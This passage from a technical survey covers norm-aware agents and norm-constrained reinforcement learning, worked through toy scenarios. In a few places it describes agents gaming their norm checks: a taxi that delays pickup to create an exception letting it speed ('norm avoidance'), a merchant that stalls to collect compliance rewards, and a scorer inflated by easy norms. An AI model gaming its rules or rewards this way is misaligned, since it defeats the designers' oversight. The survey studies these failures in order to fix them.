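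4. *Schedule them.* The agent considers the plans from the highest priority down. It drops a plan that would violate a prohibition with a higher priority than the plan's goal. It also drops a plan that cannot meet its deadline, or that would make a plan already chosen miss one. It carries out the full-attention plans in order of deadline.

Alechina and colleagues use the example of an academic who has promised to review papers and then has a family emergency. In a version with invented figures, the emergency takes three hours and must be dealt with in the next four. The academic also has two four-hour reviews to write, one for a major conference due in ten hours and one for a workshop due in eight. The emergency has the highest priority, followed by the conference review and then the workshop review.

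The emergency takes up hours 0 to 3, and the agent schedules the conference review for hours 3 to 7. The workshop review has the earlier deadline, so the agent tries to insert it before the conference review. The conference review would then finish at hour 11, an hour late, so the agent drops the workshop review and accepts the sanction. If the conference review were due at hour 11, the agent would do both, starting with the less important workshop review.

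Suppose that reviewers must not pass papers to a colleague, and that the agent ranks the sanction for doing so between the two penalties for lateness. The agent would reject a plan to have a colleague write the workshop review, but it could adopt the same plan for the conference review.

The priorities form a lexicographic ordering, so no number of lower-ranked considerations can outweigh a higher-ranked one. If agent 1 ranks the cleaning duty above picking, it will give up any number of apples to clean the river. If it instead ranks an apple above the sanction, it will accept any number of these sanctions for one apple.

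### What the N-2APL theorem guarantees

Alechina and colleagues prove that an N-2APL agent is "norm-aware rational" and that it can reach its decision quickly. To be norm-aware rational, an agent must choose plans that can all meet their deadlines, and at least one of the following must be true of every plan it leaves out:

- The plan could not meet its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit alongside chosen plans that all have the same priority or a higher one.
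- It would violate a prohibition with the same priority or a higher one.

The proof relies on the order in which the agent considers its plans. When a plan doesn't fit, every plan already in the schedule has equal or higher priority. The time needed grows only with the square of the number of plans.

This guarantee does not ensure that an agent finds the best set of plans. Suppose plans A, B and C have equal priority, and A rules out both B and C, but B and C can be carried out together. An agent that chooses A alone is norm-aware rational, although it could have achieved two equally important goals instead of one. Finding the best set is an NP-complete problem, so no method can always solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This matters less for a simulated agent with few plans. With ten plans, for example, it could check all 1,024 combinations.

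The speed also depends on restrictions in the language. Prohibitions cannot have deadlines because scheduling around them would be intractable. N-2APL therefore could not fully express the norm that agent 2 must stay out of the river until agent 1 finishes cleaning.

An agent also abandons a duty as soon as it can no longer meet the deadline, because it will incur the sanction anyway. This treats every duty as worthless once it is late, like the delivery of a wedding cake after the wedding. If agent 1 has nine steps left for a cleaning job that takes ten, it won't start, even though both agents would benefit from a cleaner river.

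### Ranking plans by the norms they would violate

A norm can come into force while the agent is carrying out a plan. Meneguzzi and colleagues' normative BDI architecture allows for this by simulating each available plan step by step and updating the agent's beliefs and norms after every action. It then gives the plan a score:

value of the goals achieved + (norms fulfilled × fulfilment weight) − (norms violated × violation weight)

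In their example, area 1 is at risk of flooding. The plan is to close the area, evacuate its residents to another area, and send in emergency services from a third area with a higher number than the second. Closing area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, which activates a ban on evacuating anyone there. A check before the start of the plan would miss this ban. Another norm requires emergency services to come from areas 2 to 4. With both weights set to 1 and no separate value for the goals, the six versions of the plan score as follows:

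| Evacuate to | Send services from | Ban on evacuating to area 2 | Duty to use nearby services | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 2 | Area 3 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 4 | Violated | Fulfilled | 0 |
| Area 2 | Area 5 | Violated | Violated | −2 |
| Area 3 | Area 4 | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | 2 |
| Area 3 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |
| Area 4 | Area 5 | Fulfilled | Violated | 0 |

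The agent chooses the fourth version. If that version were unavailable, four others would tie, even though moving people into an unsafe area seems much worse than sending help from slightly too far away. A designer could correct this by giving each norm its own weight.

Counting fulfilled norms as a benefit also means that an agent could raise its score by activating norms that are easy to keep. The fourth version, for example, gains a point for keeping the ban on area 2, which the plan itself activated. Setting the fulfilment weight to zero prevents this. If the goals also have no value, any plan with a negative score violates a norm, so the agent can use the score as a filter.

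The simulation also ends when the plan does, so a duty that is still pending doesn't count as violated. Suppose agent 1 has 20 steps to clean the river and repeatedly chooses between two plans. Picking apples takes five steps and is worth 2. Cleaning takes ten steps and is worth only the fulfilment weight of 1. A violation subtracts 10. The agent chooses to pick apples at the start, after five steps and after ten, because each of these plans ends before the deadline. After 15 steps, it no longer has time to clean and cannot avoid the violation. Longer plans would reveal the problem sooner, but the programmer would have to write them.

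### Arguments over whole plans

Shams and colleagues first developed a way to compare whole plans numerically. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that advises rescuers after an earthquake. Running a hospital adds 25 to a plan's score, organising a camp for survivors adds 18, and failing to stop the supply of contaminated water subtracts 10. A plan that achieves both goals but leaves the water running therefore scores 33, while a plan that only organises the camp and violates no norms scores 18. The scores do not show whether the violation was necessary.

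*Normative Practical Reasoning via Argumentation and Dialogue*, by Shams, De Vos and colleagues, presents a parallel version of the model that uses arguments instead. A planning problem is a tuple (FL, Δ, A, G, N). FL is the set of basic statements that can be true or false, and Δ is the subset true at the start. A is the set of actions, each with preconditions, effects and a duration. G is the set of goals. N is the set of norms, each of which requires or forbids one action for a limited time after another action. A plan is a timed sequence of actions that achieves at least one goal.

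For each plan, the program creates one argument for carrying it out, one for each achievable goal, and one for each norm that the plan activates. The arguments for goals that the plan misses and norms that it violates attack the argument for the plan. Arguments for conflicting goals and norms also attack each other, but an attack on a goal or norm fails if the agent ranks the target above the attacker.

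A plan is justified if its argument belongs to an admissible set, which must attack every argument that attacks it. So for every goal the plan misses and every norm it violates, the plan must satisfy a conflicting goal or norm that the agent does not rank lower.

In their example, an agent has three goals: to go on strike, to submit a report and to obtain a certificate. Going on strike means staying away from the office and from meetings, but the agent has to be at the office to submit the report. Four norms apply:

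- *N1.* After getting company funding, the agent must attend a meeting.
- *N2.* After taking maternity leave, it must not go to the office.
- *N3.* After taking maternity leave, it must not attend a meeting.
- *N4.* After taking a theory test, it must attend an interview.

The meeting and the interview can clash. The agent ranks submitting the report above N2, and N4 above N1. It has four plans:

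| Plan | Goals achieved | Norms complied with | Norms violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report | N1 | None |
| 2 | Report, certificate | N4 | N1 |
| 3 | Report, certificate | N3, N4 | N1, N2 |
| 4 | Strike, certificate | N2, N3, N4 | N1 |

Plan 1 is not justified because it misses the certificate, and nothing it achieves conflicts with getting one. The other three plans are justified. Plans 2 and 3 miss the strike because the agent submits the report, and plan 4 misses the report because the agent is on strike. All three violate N1 because the agent attends the interview instead. Plan 3 also violates N2, but only to submit the report, which the agent ranks above complying with N2.

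The program then compares the justified plans by their goals. It uses the agent's preferences if they are complete enough and otherwise counts the goals each plan achieves. All three plans achieve two goals, so the program compares their violations. Plan 3 has two violations and the others have one each, so plans 2 and 4 tie for best.

The program can also explain its choice in a dialogue. If a user asks why plan 4 doesn't submit the report, it answers that the plan achieves the strike goal, which conflicts with submitting the report. If the user asks about the violation of N1, it cites N4. Shams and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether people find such explanations convincing.

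Plan 1 is the only plan that violates no norms, but the program rejects it before comparing violations, because the test of justification treats a missed goal as seriously as a violated norm. A designer can tell the program to compare norms before goals, but the program would still reject plan 1 because the test comes first. An agent that should put compliance first would need a different test.

The 2019 version adds timing, so two requirements conflict only in plans where their periods clash. In its earthquake example, the preferred plan achieves both goals. The agent builds a shelter, detects contamination and stops the water supply. It must stop the water within two steps of detecting contamination, but must not stop it within three steps of building a shelter. Detecting the contamination earlier could have avoided this conflict.

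Shams and colleagues report that the agent switches to a plan without the hospital if it ranks the ban on stopping the water above running the hospital. This does not follow from their definitions, under which a prohibition conflicts with a goal when the forbidden action would help to achieve the goal. Stopping the water does not help a hospital that needs it. Under these definitions, the duty to stop the water justifies violating the ban, and the hospital's rank makes no difference.

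### Explicit reasons and hand-written plans

The main advantage of these designs is that a person can find the reason for a decision. In BOID, the reason is the rank of a rule. In N-2APL, it may be a deadline the agent could not meet or a sanction it wanted to avoid. In the argument-based model, it is the goal or norm that conflicted with the one the agent gave up. Formal definitions also let a reader check the explanation, and a reader who does this for the earthquake example can find that the explanation is wrong.

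These reasons depend on the accuracy of the information that a programmer supplies. N-2APL and the normative BDI architecture need a library of plans. Shams and colleagues' program generates its own plans, but someone has to specify the preconditions, effects and duration of every action. If the conference review took eight hours instead of four, the N-2APL agent would drop a workshop review that it could have finished and then miss the deadline for the conference review. A language model could save much of this work by drafting plans and estimating their durations, but the theorem would not cover the model's mistakes.

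The models also assume that actions have known outcomes. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' architecture, actions always succeed, and in Shams and colleagues' model nothing can interrupt them. Other agents make these assumptions unrealistic. In the orchard, agent 2 may plan to pick an apple in its own plot and arrive to find that agent 1 has stolen it. The architecture in Shams and colleagues' 2017 paper lets an agent replan from the state where its plan failed. But the agent doesn't use other agents' goals to predict their actions, so agent 2 would notice the conflict only after losing the apple.

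## Checking an agent's actions against norms as it acts

With reinforcement learning, an agent can learn a policy without hand-written plans or an advance description of what its actions do. But the learned policy is a table of numbers or a neural network, so a designer cannot read or edit norms in it. One solution is to keep the norms in a separate program that checks the trained agent's options at every step and restricts its choice.

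### The normative supervisor

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci, Ciabattoni and Governatori introduced a program of this kind, the normative supervisor. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, sets out the procedure it follows whenever the agent enters a new state:

1. *Translate the state.* The labels that are true in the state, such as "in the other's plot", become facts.
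2. *Translate the norms.* Each obligation or prohibition becomes a rule in defeasible deontic logic, and each explicit permission becomes a defeater, which can only block other rules. The designer states which of two contradictory rules prevails. Extra rules state that the agent can take only one action at a time, so a duty to take one action forbids all the others.
3. *Query the theorem prover.* SPINdle works out which actions are obligatory and which are forbidden.
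4. *Filter the actions.* If one action is obligatory, the supervisor offers only that action. Otherwise it removes the forbidden ones.
5. *Find the lesser evil.* If no action is left, the supervisor counts the rules in force that each action conflicts with, and offers the actions with the fewest conflicts.

The agent then takes the remaining action with the highest Q-value. For agent 2 at the boundary, stealing the apple has a Q-value of 1, and walking to its own tree has one of 0.59. The supervisor removes the theft, so the agent walks to its own tree. An explicit permission to pick there would block the prohibition, and the theft would remain available.

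The supervisor does not need to know the probabilities of moving between states. It only needs a function that labels the current state.

The 2021 version removed an action only if the prover could show that the action itself was forbidden. This caused problems with constitutive rules, which say that one action counts as another. Suppose a merchant under attack by bandits must negotiate, and that handing over its goods and singing both count as negotiating. If the designer turns each rule into a duty, the merchant must both sing and hand over its goods, and because it can take only one action at a time, each duty forbids the other action. Neufeld's 2024 version adds the proposed action to the facts and finds a violation if the prover can derive a duty but cannot derive that the duty is fulfilled. Singing is therefore not a violation, because the prover can derive that the merchant negotiates,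 but fighting is, because the prover cannot derive this.

### Shields and contrary-to-duty obligations

A shield also restricts an agent's actions, but it starts from a formula in temporal logic. Before the agent acts, a program uses the formula and a simplified model of the environment, including the behaviour of any adversaries, to calculate how likely each action is to lead to a violation later. The shield then blocks the actions for which this probability is too high. Some shields offer the agent only safe actions, as the supervisor does, while others correct the agent's choice if it is unsafe.

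In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues compared the supervisor with temporal-logic specifications of the kind that a shield enforces. One norm base forbids the merchant to deforest and counts picking up wood as deforestation, but permits the merchant to pick up wood if it is carrying none. Both methods led to the same behaviour, in which the merchant arrived at the market with one piece of wood. The two methods also produced matching behaviour when cutting down a tree counted as deforestation too.

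The methods differed on the norm base with a contrary-to-duty obligation, under which the merchant must avoid dangerous areas but must negotiate if it is in one. The formulas either kept the merchant at home or let it cross both dangerous areas. Under the supervisor, the merchant handed over its goods in the first area, which it could not avoid, and went around the second.

The supervisor recomputes the duties in every state, so it can require negotiation in the first area and still forbid the merchant to enter the second. A single formula has to either keep the first duty for the whole run or drop it.

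Neufeld and colleagues did not run a shield, because the tool they wanted to use was still under development. Instead, they hand-picked the best paths that the formulas allowed in a version of the game without chance. The comparison is therefore evidence of what the formulas can express, but not of how well a working shield performs.

### When no single step is a violation

By contrast, the supervisor cannot handle obligations that extend over time, as Neufeld acknowledges. The cleaning norm shows why. Suppose the river has just passed 30%, agent 1 has 20 steps to clean it, and cleaning takes ten steps.

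| Steps left | Can agent 1 still comply? | Result of checking "pick an apple" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | No violation |
| 10 | Only if it starts now | No violation |
| 9 | No | No violation |
| 0 | No | Violation, as for every other action |

If agent 1 earns more by picking apples than by cleaning, it picks apples the whole time. By the time the supervisor detects a violation, every action is equally bad, so removing any of them would not help.

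The designer could replace the norm with a duty to clean as soon as the river is too dirty, but agent 1 would then lose the time that the original norm allows. A duty to start when ten steps are left would be closer to the original norm, but the designer would have to calculate the latest safe starting time, including the walk to the river, and recalculate it whenever the environment changed. A shield calculates this from its model. With ten steps left, it would block agent 1 from picking an apple, because doing so would make a violation certain.

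Hatschka and colleagues encountered a small version of this problem when they filtered the moves of a Pac-Man player that must not eat ghosts. They also had to forbid the player from stopping where a ghost could move into it. Even then, the player could eat a ghost if it reached both the ghost and the pellet that makes ghosts edible in the same move.

Checking only the present step can also create conflicts that planning would have avoided. In one of Neufeld's examples, a self-driving car has learned a route along a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, so it has to turn back and find another route. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or turn back illegally. If its training had included the norm, the car could have learned a different route.

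### Using the verdicts as training feedback

Neufeld's 2022 method, norm-guided reinforcement learning, uses the supervisor during training for this reason. The agent can try any action, but the prover checks each one. A forbidden action receives a penalty of −1, recorded separately from the ordinary reward. The agent learns two Q-values for each action, one for future penalties and one for future reward. It keeps the actions with the best penalty value, then chooses the one with the highest reward value. The car can now learn that an early turn leads to a penalty much later. As with the original supervisor, the designer has to provide only labels, not a model of the environment.

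This is a lexicographic ordering, so the size of the penalty doesn't affect how policies are ranked. Changing it from −1 to −50 multiplies every policy's expected penalty by 50.

In a small Pac-Man game, training alone reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The supervisor alone eliminated them but made the player lose more often. Using both gave the best results overall, with the most wins and almost no violations.

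The method also fails on contrary-to-duty obligations. The merchant learned the right route but fought the bandits in the first dangerous area. Fighting violated two norms and handing over the goods violated one, but each action cost a single penalty, and fighting was more profitable. Neufeld's 2024 version adds violation counting to correct this. The agent now chooses in three stages:

1. It keeps the actions with the lowest expected future penalty.
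2. From these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms at the present step.
3. From these, it takes the action with the highest expected reward.

With this change, the merchant handed over its goods. In another map, the merchant chose to enter the second dangerous area because avoiding it would have forced the merchant through two more, resulting in two violations instead of one. The original supervisor would have prevented this choice, since it removes a forbidden action whenever a lawful one is available.

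Neufeld proves that this policy minimises an expected "non-compliance count", which is the number of steps with at least one violation, with later steps discounted. An agent would therefore prefer one step that violates three norms to two steps that violate one each. With γ = 0.9, it would also prefer two violations, ten and eleven steps from now, to one violation now, because the later two add up to about 0.66 and the immediate one counts as 1. Alcaraz recommends not discounting violations when runs are finite.

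Counting also treats all norms as equally important. The logic's priorities help only when two rules directly contradict each other, so they cannot settle a dilemma in which an agent has time for only one of two duties. Where priorities apply, an agent that follows the stronger norm receives no penalty, even if it caused the conflict. Neufeld accepts this for a parent who speeds to save a dying child, but suggests that an agent responsible for its own dilemma should perhaps still be penalized.

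Running a theorem prover at every training step is slow. Neufeld instead builds a table in advance, called a "normative filter", that gives the number of violations for every combination of relevant labels and actions. Building the table for the merchant took 484 milliseconds, and using it cut the time for 500 training episodes from 733 to about 3 milliseconds. However, the table doubles in size with each new label, so with 20 labels and eight actions it would have more than 8 million entries.

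A trained agent no longer holds the norms in readable form, so its Q-values cannot be used to explain a violation. Neufeld proposes running the supervisor again whenever a violation occurs, to record which norms were in force and which alternative actions would have violated fewer.

### Repairing a policy when the norms change

If a designer adds a norm after training, an agent that learned from penalties has to train again. Adam and Eiter's *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* presents a framework meant to avoid this. When the learned policy would violate a norm, an answer set solver produces an emergency plan for a limited number of future steps. The plan avoids violations if possible and otherwise minimises their cost, and the agent can keep operating under real-time limits.

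Planning ahead requires more knowledge than checking a single step, because the solver needs rules for what each action does. The solver must also look far enough ahead. If it considered only the next five steps, it would detect agent 1's cleaning deadline when five steps were left, too late for a job that takes ten. *Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) combines similar planning with Q-learning in a game on a frozen lake, where actions can have unintended results.

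An emergency plan overrides an agent's policy without changing it, so the agent may need the same correction next time. In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) aim instead to teach agents ethical norms "on the fly". Their method is for deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network so that agents can work in environments with too many states to list.

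### Learning the constraints from demonstrations

All these methods require someone to write the norms. Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, instead derive them from the behaviour of agents that already comply. The learner treats an action as obligatory in a state if all these agents take it there, and treats their actions as permitted if they differ. It treats anything it has not seen as forbidden. It uses reinforcement learning only to choose between permitted actions.

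They tested the method in a simulated supermarket, where a shopper had to find the baskets. The method found a single obligatory action in 278 (80%) of the 349 locations where the shopper had a decision to make. The constrained learner completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an ordinary learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. This comparison doesn't count the training of the agent that provided the demonstrations, which took 2,500 episodes with a penalty for every violation.

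A second algorithm identifies what changes between places that all the demonstrators visit. From two shopping trips, it inferred duties to get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave the store. Not all of these are clearly norms. Alcaraz objects that the approach cannot distinguish duty from convenience, since people may always take the lift to the tenth floor without being obliged to. Scheutz and Little accept that an "obligatory" action may only be the best one.

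The learner doesn't need a model of the environment, but the environment must be one where actions always succeed. If a random outcome puts the learner in a state no demonstrator has visited, every action there is forbidden and it has no guidance on how to get back. Scheutz and Little point out that shields don't solve this problem either, because shields rely on every state having a safe action.

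Scheutz and Little also argue that a learner restricted to observed actions cannot violate a norm. This holds only if the state records everything the norm depends on. Suppose a demonstrator in the orchard picks three apples from one tree and then leaves to clean the river. If the state does not include the time, the restriction allows the learner both to pick and to leave at that tree, so it could keep picking past the deadline.

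### Stakeholders who disagree about exceptions

Alcaraz's 2026 pipeline keeps explicit norms but lets several stakeholders contribute exceptions to them. Each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of rules that produces arguments from the facts of a situation. After every training step, a program called the judge combines these arguments to determine whether each norm applied.

In one example, an autonomous taxi stops on a city road to pick up a customer, although a norm forbids stopping there. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are exempt. The police avatar replies that there is a parking space nearby, which defeats the exemption. Nothing attacks the police argument, so the norm applies and the taxi receives a violation signal of −1. If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of stakeholders can decide which one prevails. If it doesn't, the norm does not apply.

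Like Neufeld's agents, the taxi learns separate values for violations and reward. Suppose it has learned these values for its next action:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The agent first discards the two actions that violate a norm, then chooses to drive at 50. A more tolerant version also considers actions whose expected violations are within a set margin of the lowest possible. In a test on a small grid with a margin of one, the tolerant agent took a shortcut across the pavement, while the strict agent stayed off it. But the margin applies to each choice separately, so it does not limit the total violations in a run.

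The judge assesses what happened, so the avatars do not have to predict the results of actions, and the agent needs no model of the environment. After training, the designer can remove the avatars, which may contain company secrets, and reconnect them to investigate an accident. An operator can also switch a known norm on or off while the agent runs, but adding a new norm requires more training. Alcaraz provides an algorithm, ARIA, that extracts exceptions from classified examples to reduce the work of writing the arguments.

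The tests also revealed a problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. In one version of the taxi environment, the agent was not penalized for waiting before it had a passenger, and a taxi carrying a passenger in the evening was allowed to exceed the speed limit because the customer was late. The agent learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger, creating the delay that let it speed without committing a violation.

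Alcaraz's simplest remedy adds a stage between minimising violations and maximising reward, in which the agent minimises its failures to comply with norms that it made inapplicable itself. An agent counts as responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

This test can also penalise an agent for using an incentive as intended. Suppose the designer rewards agent 1 for cleaning the river by permitting it to pick in agent 2's plot. Agent 1 is responsible for this exception because it cleaned the river, so it would avoid using the permission. A more elaborate version of the remedy excuses an agent that created the exception while properly pursuing another goal, but the designer would have to label a clean river as one of agent 1's goals.

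## Learning from penalties for violations

An agent that counts violations and rewards separately, like Alcaraz's taxi, never has to convert one into the other. But standard learning software accepts only a single reward, so its users have to decide how much reward to subtract for each violation. If the penalty for a norm is too small, the agent breaks the norm whenever doing so earns more reward, but a penalty that is too large may lead it to break a more important norm to avoid breaking this one.

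### Suspending a norm at a cost

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, penalize violations in a planner that is given the probabilities of moving between states and does not have to learn them. They write each norm as an LTL formula and weight it by importance. Earlier planners of this kind looked for the policy most likely to satisfy a whole specification. When norms conflict, no policy can satisfy them all, so every policy scores zero and the scores give no basis for choosing one.

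Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore let the agent suspend norms. At every step, the agent decides for each norm whether to keep it or suspend it. If it keeps the norm, the norm's automaton reads the step as usual. If it suspends the norm, the automaton stays in its current state, as though the step had not happened, and the agent incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. Later costs count for less:

violation cost = Σ γᵗ · (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

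The planner finds the policy with the lowest expected penalty before the agent starts. After every step, the agent also reconsiders its past suspensions, in case a different set would now account for its history with a lower penalty. The planner only narrows down the actions, so another program can pick the most rewarding one left.

They tested the planner on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot with four norms:

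| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all the rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them be injured | 40,000 |

The robot looks after two rooms. A person moves between them with a probability of 0.125 at each step, and γ is 0.99. There are four scenarios:

- *Ordinary cleaning.* Only the cleaning norm applies. The robot cannot comply at every step, because the person keeps making messes and the battery runs down. It suspends the norm from time to time to recharge, since a flat battery would end its cleaning for good.
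- *The puddle.* Vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, against 200 for the damage, so the robot waits. If the person makes a mess in the other room, it cleans that in the meantime.
- *Broken glass.* The glass would damage the robot and injure the person on entering the room. Leaving it for one step costs at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. Vacuuming it costs 200, so the robot accepts the damage.
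- *The phone call.* The robot can now warn the person about the glass, but has an 80% chance of interrupting a phone call. The interruption costs 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96, and leaving the glass on the floor for ever costs 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 103.96 is below 200, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass.

The decision about the phone call depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the total penalty for a permanently dirty room would be 1,000 instead of 100, and the robot would vacuum up the glass. Kasenberg and Scheutz accept that it is debatable whether later violations should count for less.

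Discounting also makes the weights rank the violations. Penalties for endless dirt total at most 100, so no amount of dirt can justify one step of damage. Penalties for endless damage total at most 20,000, half the penalty for one certain injury. But the ranking doesn't hold for risks. The robot would accept a 0.4% chance of injuring someone, an expected penalty of 160, to avoid a single step of damage.

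The planner needs a complete model of the environment, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, each ordinary action comes in 16 versions, one for every combination of kept and suspended norms. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that this line of work was feasible only in small domains. They also describe a later method that infers the weights from the behaviour of an agent that already follows the norms, so a designer does not have to choose numbers such as 200 and 40,000.

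### Restraining bolts

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to influence an agent that has no model of its environment. A restraining bolt, named after the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*, is a separate program that runs an automaton for each of the designer's LTLf formulas. Whenever the run so far satisfies a formula, the bolt gives the agent an extra reward. It also gives the agent each automaton's current state, so the agent learns over an MDP extended with those states.

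The agent does not need to perceive everything the formulas mention. In one test, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. Every guest should get exactly one of each, and minors should get no alcohol. The robot perceives only where people and objects are, while the bolt keeps track of each guest's identity, age and previous servings. With two guests, the robot learned to follow the rules after about a minute of simulation. Another test used Breakout, a video game in which the player clears bricks with a ball. Two players learned with the same bolt to clear the columns from left to right, although one could shoot at the bricks and the other could only move its paddle.

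De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy from its own state and the states of the automata. One step of the proof assumes that, once these states are known, the hidden facts make no further difference to what happens next. This won't hold in every environment. The guests at the simulated party had fixed seats. If they changed seats between runs, the best policy would depend on whether the guest in front of the robot was a minor, but the robot could not tell this from its own state or the states of the automata.

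The bolt does not guarantee compliance, either during training or afterwards. The agent may be unable to satisfy the designer's formula, or the bolt's rewards may be too small compared with those for the agent's own task.

### Why rewarding compliance makes an agent stall

Conditional norms cause a more serious problem. For example, the formula "always (at a tree → do not extract wood)" is true of any run in which the agent has not yet reached a tree, so the bolt rewards the agent at every step for complying with a norm that isn't in force. When Neufeld and colleagues tried this in 2024, the agent prolonged its run to collect more rewards and got stuck in cycles.

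They work through a small example. A merchant starts in a dangerous area and can pass a rock and a tree on its way to a market. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it sells. A norm forbids taking wood, and the bolt pays r for every step at which the merchant complies. With γ = 0.9, three policies have these values:

| Policy | Value from the task | Value from the bolt |
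|---|---|---|
| Take only ore to the market | 75.4 | 6.51r |
| Take ore and wood to the market | 143.0 | 5.86r |
| Stay in the dangerous area for 15 steps | −10.3 | 7.94r |

The designer wants the merchant to take only ore. This beats taking both ore and wood only if r is above 103.1, and it beats staying in the dangerous area only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

The figure of 103.1 depends on the assumption that the merchant loses only one payment for the theft of wood. The formula doesn't support this, because "always" remains false for the rest of the run once the merchant has broken the norm. If the merchant lost all its later payments too, r would only have to exceed 22.0, and any value between 22 and 60 would work. The stalling problem would return without the limit of 15 steps, because staying in the dangerous area would then be worth 10r. The merchant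 would go to the market only if r was below 21.6, so again no value would work.

### Penalties for violations

Neufeld and colleagues solve this problem with a normative restraining bolt, which pairs each norm's violation specification with a penalty. At every step, the agent receives

R(s, a) − (the penalties rᵢ of all the norms it violates at that step).

A norm now affects the reward only when it is in force. In the example, a penalty of r for taking wood reduces the value of the second policy to 143.0 − 0.656r and leaves the other two unchanged. The penalty still has to exceed 103.1, but it no longer has an upper limit, because the merchant earns nothing by staying in the dangerous area.

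An explicit permission becomes a reward that cancels a penalty. Suppose the designer of the orchard permits agent 1 to pick in agent 2's plot just after cleaning the river. The bolt deducts r whenever agent 1 picks there and adds r back if agent 1 has just cleaned. The permission never gives the agent a net reward, because the agent receives the added r only at a step where it also incurs the penalty.

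In 2024, the designers still had to find the penalties by trial and error. They set penalties of 5 for entering a dangerous area, 120 for failing to hand over goods to bandits there, 100 for taking wood and 50 for missing a sundown deadline. The right sizes are hard to guess, partly because discounting weakens penalties that come late. If agent 1 neglects the river and incurs a penalty of 10 after 21 steps, with γ = 0.9 that penalty is worth only 1.1 at the start, barely more than one apple.

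### One objective per norm

With the ordered normative restraining bolt, which Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2025, the designer no longer has to guess the penalties. The designer supplies and ranks the violation specifications, and a program calculates the penalties from them.

Each norm becomes a separate objective. A policy then has a list of values instead of a single one. For each norm, the list contains minus the expected number of violations, with later violations discounted, and its last entry is the expected reward from the task. If V₁ is the value for the highest-ranked norm, V₂ the value for the next, and so on, the program has to find a *prioritised compliance policy*:

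1. Start with the set of all policies, Π₁.
2. Keep only the policies that have the highest V₁ in every state. Call this set Π₂.
3. From Π₂, keep only those with the highest V₂ in every state, and continue in the same way through all N norms.

Any policy that remains after every step is a prioritised compliance policy. At least one always exists, even if the norms conflict, because each step keeps the best policies from a non-empty set. This is a lexicographic ordering of the norms. Reward is not part of the definition and can only be used to choose between the remaining policies.

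To turn the ranking into penalties, the program has to compare the wanted policy with other policies. It can ignore most of them, because an agent that subtracts penalties from reward will only choose a policy that is best for some set of penalties. These policies form the *convex hull*, and the program finds them with convex hull value iteration, a method that Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008. Ordinary value iteration stores one number for each state and improves it repeatedly. The convex hull version stores, for each state, all the lists of values that could be best.

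Let the score of a policy be its expected reward minus the penalties for its expected violations. The smallest sufficient penalties are the solution to a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem:

- *Minimise* r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N.
- *Subject to:* the wanted policy's score is higher than that of every other policy in the convex hull by at least a small margin, ε, and every penalty is above zero.

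Suppose there are two norms and three policies in the hull:

| Policy | Minus violations of norm 1 | Minus violations of norm 2 | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 5 | 5 − r₂ |
| B | −1 | 0 | 8 | 8 − r₁ |
| C | 0 | −2 | 12 | 12 − 2r₂ |

Without penalties, the agent would choose C, which has the highest reward. If norm 1 outranks norm 2, the ranking eliminates B for violating norm 1, then C for violating norm 2 more often than A does. A is therefore the desired policy, although it has the lowest reward.

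Policy A beats C only if 5 − r₂ > 12 − 2r₂, which means r₂ > 7. It beats B only if 5 − r₂ > 8 − r₁, which means r₁ > r₂ + 3. The penalties must so exceed 10 for norm 1 and 7 for norm 2. At exactly 10 and 7, all three policies score −2, which is why the linear program needs a margin. A margin of ε = 0.1 gives penalties of 10.2 and 7.1, so A scores −2.1 and the other two score −2.2.

The designer cannot adjust these penalties independently. If the designer raised r₂ to 9 to discourage violations of norm 2, A would score −4 and B would still score −2.2, so the agent would switch to B and violate the more important norm. Larger penalties are safe only if r₁ stays more than 3 above r₂.

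Reversing the ranking makes B the desired policy. This requires a penalty of just over 2 for violating norm 2 and almost none for violating norm 1, because B already earns more than A and only needs to earn more than C.

### The Travelling Merchant

Several of the tests described so far use the Travelling Merchant, an environment that Neufeld and colleagues introduced in 2022. The merchant crosses a grid map from its home to the market. It earns a reward for each resource it gathers and each item it unloads at the market, and loses reward if it unloads anywhere else. When bandits attack, it can fight, hand over its goods or try to escape, though in these tests escape always fails. Without norms, the best policy is to take the route with the most resources and fight in every dangerous area along the way.

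The 2025 study used the environment for three case studies with computed penalties:

| Case | Norm | Penalty | The merchant's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Reach the market before sundown (ranked first) | 15.5 | It arrived on time, through a dangerous area it could not avoid. |
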